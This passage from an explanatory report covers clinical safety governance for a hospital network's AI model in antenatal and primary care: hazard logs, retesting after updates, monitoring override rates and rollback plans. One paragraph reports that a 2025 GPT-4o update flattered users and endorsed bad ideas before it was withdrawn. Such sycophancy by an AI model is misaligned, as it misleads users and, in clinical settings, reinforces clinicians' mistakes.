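| Controls | The gate treats an old entry as unknown, the classifier looks for signs of pregnancy in the question, and the reviewer sees the date of the entry |
| Evidence for the controls | Tests in which staff delete the field, and planted errors in the review queue |
| Remaining risk | Neither the woman nor the clinician suspects a pregnancy |
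| Owner | Obstetric lead |

The line on evidence is the most important. If the network lists "clinician review" as a control, it also has to show how often its reviewers catch this error.

Sources differ on how binding DCB0160 is. Oskrochi and colleagues call it a legal requirement. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes a weaker current duty to "have regard to" the standards, and adds that future versions will probably use stronger powers that Parliament has since granted. Under either reading, a hospital that ignored the standards would have a hard time defending itself, because the NHS tells adopters not to adopt technology that fails them.

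DCB0160 is being revised, and the consultation on the revision closed on September 11, 2026. In 11 focus groups held for the review in 2025, participants named AI governance as a critical gap and asked for stronger monitoring after launch. The 2018 text gives hospitals a sound way to record hazards, but it is not enough for a language model that changes every few months.

### American guidance and disclosure rules

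American hospitals have no equivalent of DCB0160. The closest guidance is *Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, which the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published in September 2025. The Joint Commission accredits American hospitals, and CHAI brings together health systems and technology companies. They describe the seven-part guidance as initial and high-level. Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* notes that it is voluntary.

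The CHAI and Joint Commission advice on monitoring and vendors is most relevant to the network's documents. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*, hospitals should scale monitoring to the risk and name the people responsible for it. They should also ask vendors how they validated a tool, whether they can help validate it locally, and how they checked for bias. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a Viewpoint in JAMA, lists further elements, including requests for model cards (short standard descriptions of a model) and confidential reports of AI safety events to independent bodies.

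In 2026 the Joint Commission added a certification for hospitals, and CHAI released more detailed playbooks, as Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the certification programme assesses the organisation and doesn't certify individual AI products or uses. A certified hospital could therefore still have an assistant that nobody has validated for pregnant women. The committee should not accept a certificate from a vendor or department in place of a validation report.

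Federal rules can help the network get the model information it needs for the validation report. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health record software have had to give users 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply as part of it, including the tool's intended use, its training data, and how the developer tested and maintains it. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider deregulation, so the network should check the proposal's status before relying on the rule. It should also write the items it needs into its contract, because the rule doesn't cover every company that sells a separate AI tool.

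### Which changes require retesting

Ngwu recommends reassessing the system, in proportion to the risk, when the software version, data feeds, devices, patient population or workflows change. He also wants the hospital to record the version in use independently of the vendor. The network puts this in a table.

| Change | What could go wrong | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any output could change | All the past cases and the gate's test set, then a silent trial before drug proposals return |
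| Prompt (the standing instructions to the model) | The assistant may omit warnings or agree too readily | All the past cases, comparing old answers with new ones |
| Knowledge source, such as a new guideline | The right answers may have changed | New reference answers for the affected topics, then a test on those topics |
| Gate rule | The gate may release outputs that it used to hold | The gate's test set, including the deliberate faults |
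| Data feed | Facts may arrive late or in another format | A short silent trial |
| Patient group | Almost everything | The full six-step validation |

People easily underestimate a change in the knowledge source because the software stays the same. Suppose a new guideline lowers the blood pressure target in pregnancy. If the test still uses the old reference answers, an assistant that follows the guideline correctly will fail and one that ignores it will pass. Clinicians therefore have to revise the answers before anyone runs the test.

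Retesting can take less clinician time than the original validation. The network can run the old and new versions on the same 480 drug cases and have clinicians read only those in which the drug, dose or urgency has changed. If 40 answers differ, two clinicians need a combined total of about seven hours to review them, compared with 80 hours for the whole set. A language model's answers can also vary without an update, so the network should first run the old version twice. If the answers from those two runs differ in 15 cases, a difference of 40 between the old and new versions is a real change.

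Two precautions make this shortcut more reliable. The network should compare each new version with both the previous version and the one it originally validated, because ten small updates can add up to a large change. It should also replace some of the cases each year so that the developer can't learn the set.

### How FDA handles planned changes

A significant change to an AI medical device normally needs a new submission to FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA review planned changes as part of the original application. The plan describes the changes, sets out how the developer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The developer can then release a modified version without another submission if the plan covers the change and the new version passes the agreed tests.

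For example, the developer of a device that predicts pre-eclampsia might plan to retrain it every year on newer records, and promise not to release a version whose sensitivity falls below 85% in any age group. The plan wouldn't normally let the developer extend the device to twin pregnancies if the original authorisation excluded them, because planned changes have to stay within the intended use.

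The network can likewise set its pass mark before anyone sees the update. But FDA's approval of a plan covers the developer's tests, which mostly use the developer's data, so the network still needs to check each planned change locally. If the blood pressure assistant isn't an authorised device, it has no such plan, and the network should ask the developer for a written list of the changes it expects to make over the year.

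### When the vendor changes a hosted model

A hosted model runs on the vendor's computers, so the vendor can replace it without touching anything in the hospital. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. The results of OpenAI's pre-release tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. A similar change in the network's assistant would be hard to notice, and it would be dangerous because a more agreeable model is more likely to repeat a clinician's mistake.

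The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) suggests contract terms for updates. The council is a coalition of American healthcare organisations that advises government on threats to the sector. The guide's examples include 30 days' notice of ordinary updates and 72 hours' notice of security patches, with detailed release notes and a test environment. The hospital should have the right to delay or reject an update, and the vendor should help it roll back the update if something breaks. The guide also warns that an update may reset security settings to their defaults, so somebody has to check them after each update.

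Thirty days' notice isn't enough for a three-month silent trial, so the right to delay an update is more useful than the notice. A small hospital may not be able to get either, because a large vendor with thousands of customers has little reason to keep an old model running for one of them.

The network can at least detect a change that the vendor doesn't announce. Every night, a program sends the assistant the same 100 questions and compares the drugs, doses and urgency in its answers with those in the stored answers. If an update changes 5% of answers, the set has about a 99% chance of including at least one changed answer. Some answers will vary even without an update, so the program compares the number of changes with the usual number. If the vendor won't keep a version unchanged at all, the network should allow only outputs that a program can check every time, such as the list of readings,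 and block drug proposals.

### Setting a monitoring limit

Some faults appear without any update, and the network looks for them by counting how often reviewers override the assistant, which means rejecting or amending its proposal. Suppose primary care reviewers check 200 dose proposals a week and have overridden 5% of them over the past year. The weekly figure will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of:

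√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 200) = 1.54 percentage points

A common limit is three standard deviations above the expected rate, here 5% + 4.6% = 9.6%. That is 19.2 out of 200, so a week with 20 overrides triggers action.

If the true override rate stays at 5%, chance alone will set off this trigger about once in seven years. The trigger works well for large changes, since each week has a slightly better than even chance of reaching 20 overrides if the true rate doubles to 10%. A rise to 7.5% has only about a 12% chance of setting it off in any given week, so the network also sets a limit on the four-week total. It expects 40 overrides in 800 reviews and acts at 59. At a true rate of 7.5%, a four-week total has about a 57% chance of reaching that limit.

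The network should also worry about a very low override count. The lower limit is 0.4%, so only a week with no overrides falls below it, and at a true rate of 5% such a week would almost never happen by chance. The assistant may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading, and the planted errors will show which.

The same formula is much less useful in the antenatal clinics. With 60 proposals a month and an override rate of 5%, the network expects three overrides a month and would act at nine. If the true rate doubled, the count would reach nine in only about one month in seven. The obstetric lead therefore reads every override herself, which takes her a few minutes a week.

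### Errors that need only one case

An override limit doesn't protect patients from a rare and severe error. If a reviewer stops one proposal for a forbidden drug, the week's override count rises only from about 10 to 11, and if she misses it, the count doesn't change.

Suppose the network tolerates one such error in 10,000 proposals and an unnoticed fault raises the rate to one in 1,000. At 200 proposals a week, the first error would occur after about five weeks on average. Waiting for three errors before pausing would take about 15 weeks and expose three patients. Pausing after a single error does little harm by comparison, because at the tolerated rate it would cause about one unnecessary pause a year.

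The network's list of single-event triggers for the antenatal clinics is short:

- the system releases a proposal for an ACE inhibitor or angiotensin receptor blocker
- a summary omits or alters a reading of 160/110 or above
- a mother or baby suffers serious harm and the assistant may have contributed
- a midwife receives a drug proposal that no obstetric clinician has approved
- the model changes without notice

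Patients often alert hospitals to errors, but Joyce and colleagues point out that they rarely see the AI behind their care, so their reports are unlikely to mention it. Duke Health has added an AI flag to its existing safety report form, which covers near misses as well as injuries. When a report carries the flag, a clinician from the AI governance programme joins the usual investigation. Concerns that aren't safety events, such as an awkward screen, go into a separate database. The network could easily add the same flag to its own form, and staff wouldn't need to learn a second reporting system.

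### Tools that hospitals and states have withdrawn

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Covid-19 had changed who was in the hospital and the likely cause of a fever, and nurses were getting too many alerts. Wong and colleagues later counted alerts at 24 American hospitals in the weeks around their first Covid-19 cases. Daily alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer inpatients, and the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

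Change control wouldn't have caught this shift in patients, because the software stayed the same. A limit on the share of patients with an alert would have caught it quickly. The decision also deprived the hospital of any true warnings from the model, though the later evaluation at Michigan suggests that the model was missing most sepsis cases.

Published accounts of hospitals withdrawing clinical AI since then are scarce, and the recent examples mostly come from authorities and vendors. Utah took a drug off Doctronic's list, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o. In June 2025, NHS England warned hospitals and general practices against using AI transcription tools that didn't meet its standards, after finding some of them in wide use. Withdrawals may be more common than these accounts suggest, because a hospital has little reason to announce that it has switched something off. When it doesn't,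 others miss the chance to check for the same fault.

### The rollback plan

A rollback can mean going back to an earlier version, moving outputs to a stricter class, or working without the assistant. The plan has to specify which of these happens after each trigger, who may order it alone, and how quickly it must happen.

| Trigger | Immediate action | Who may act alone | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
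| Release of a forbidden drug proposal | Block all drug proposals in the antenatal clinics | Any obstetric clinician or senior midwife on duty | 15 minutes |
| A missing high reading in a summary | Block summaries, and have midwives open the record | Senior midwife on duty | 15 minutes |
| An unannounced model change | Return to the earlier version if the vendor still runs it, otherwise block everything | On-call IT manager | 1 hour |
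| 20 overrides in a week in primary care | Add a second reviewer for dose proposals and investigate | Hypertension lead | 1 working day |
| The gate stops logging | Block everything | The software acts automatically | At once |

Anyone named in the table can make the rules stricter, but only the governance committee can relax them. A midwife who wrongly blocks the assistant inconveniences the clinic for a few hours, but if she had to find a committee member first, a patient could get the wrong drug in the meantime. Ngwu likewise argues that governance in general works only when someone has both the information and the authority to act.

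The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends a graduated response that starts by limiting how much the system may do, then restricts its inputs and outputs, then removes some of its functions, and can end in a full shutdown. It also recommends a plan for continuing care at each step. Graduated steps suit slow problems such as a rising override rate. For a drug forbidden in pregnancy, the network imposes a block immediately.

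Moving recommendations to a stricter class is usually the best immediate response, because the network controls its own gate. Restoring an earlier version depends on the vendor, who may have retired it, and may bring back an old security hole or an outdated guideline. If the network wants this option, it should have the vendor keep the previous version available for a fixed period and store the matching prompt, guidelines and gate policy alongside it.

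**Working without the assistant.** Joyce and colleagues want a substitute workflow ready before launch. For drug proposals this is simple, because an obstetric clinician decides without the assistant, as she did last year. The list of readings is harder to replace. The antenatal clinics have about 140 visits on a working day, and if midwives need two extra minutes per visit to find the readings themselves, the clinics lose nearly five hours of midwives' time a day. The plan should specify who covers those hours, or which appointments can wait.

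A rollback plan includes finding the affected patients, because switching off the assistant does not help a woman who went home yesterday with the wrong prescription. Suppose a faulty update ran for nine days, and the log contains about 18 drug proposals and 900 lists of readings from that version. Clinicians recheck the 18 women's treatment the same day, while a program compares the lists with the record and a nurse calls anyone whose list omitted a high reading.

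Without a log of versions and outputs, reviewing the patients affected by a software fault can become an enormous task. Oskrochi and colleagues cite a coding error in English software that calculated cardiovascular risk. The error went undetected from 2009 to 2016 and affected between 260,000 and 270,000 people, and clinicians had to review patients from those seven years. A fault in a language model would spread through a health service in much the same way.

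The council recommends tabletop exercises before launch, in which staff talk through an invented incident. These are cheap to run and will expose disagreements about who is in charge, but they won't reveal practical problems such as an on-call manager's expired password. The network therefore blocks the assistant in one clinic for a few hours twice a year, once at a weekend, and measures how long it takes to apply the block and to list the affected patients. Rehearsals also catch outdated names, which occur whenever an owner changes jobs.

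### When documents only look like safety

Some critics say that this kind of paperwork makes tools look safe without making anyone safer, and they have good evidence from England. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Among the 8,536 digital tool deployments with complete answers, 70.1% had no documented assurance under either DCB standard. The figures cover all kinds of digital tools, and the organisations reported them without outside checks. Two of the researchers also sell clinical safety services. But even a much smaller gap would show that a standard can exist for years without most users following it.

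A missing document doesn't prove that a tool is dangerous. A council of clinical safety officers argued in 2024 that systems that have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that digital faults can also stay hidden for years, as the one in the cardiovascular calculator did.

The existing safety cases may be no better. The researchers didn't grade them, but describe some that were barely altered templates, some that nobody had updated after the system changed, and some that one organisation had copied whole from another. Clinical safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, and they may have to tell a senior manager that a launch should be delayed. If NHS England enforces the revised standards by counting documents, hospitals that have no safety case will probably produce a poor one.

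Oskrochi and colleagues want trusts to be able to share assessments, which would save work but could also make it easier to copy an assessment without checking that it fits. A follow-up study, reported in EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS*, recommends balancing central assessment with local risk management, because some risks depend on how each organisation uses the tool. The network could start from another hospital's list of hazards, but it would have to test the controls itself, because due dates that arrive on time at the other hospital may arrive late in the network.

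The better reason for the paperwork is that staff can't trace patients without a record of versions, and a midwife won't block the assistant unless she is sure she is allowed to. These benefits depend on the documents being accurate, which the network can check. Every three months, someone from outside the department picks three controls from the hazard log and tries to make them fail, for instance by deleting the pregnancy field from a test record and asking for a higher dose of lisinopril. If the gate lets the proposal through, the log entry is wrong, and the network blocks drug proposals until the control works.
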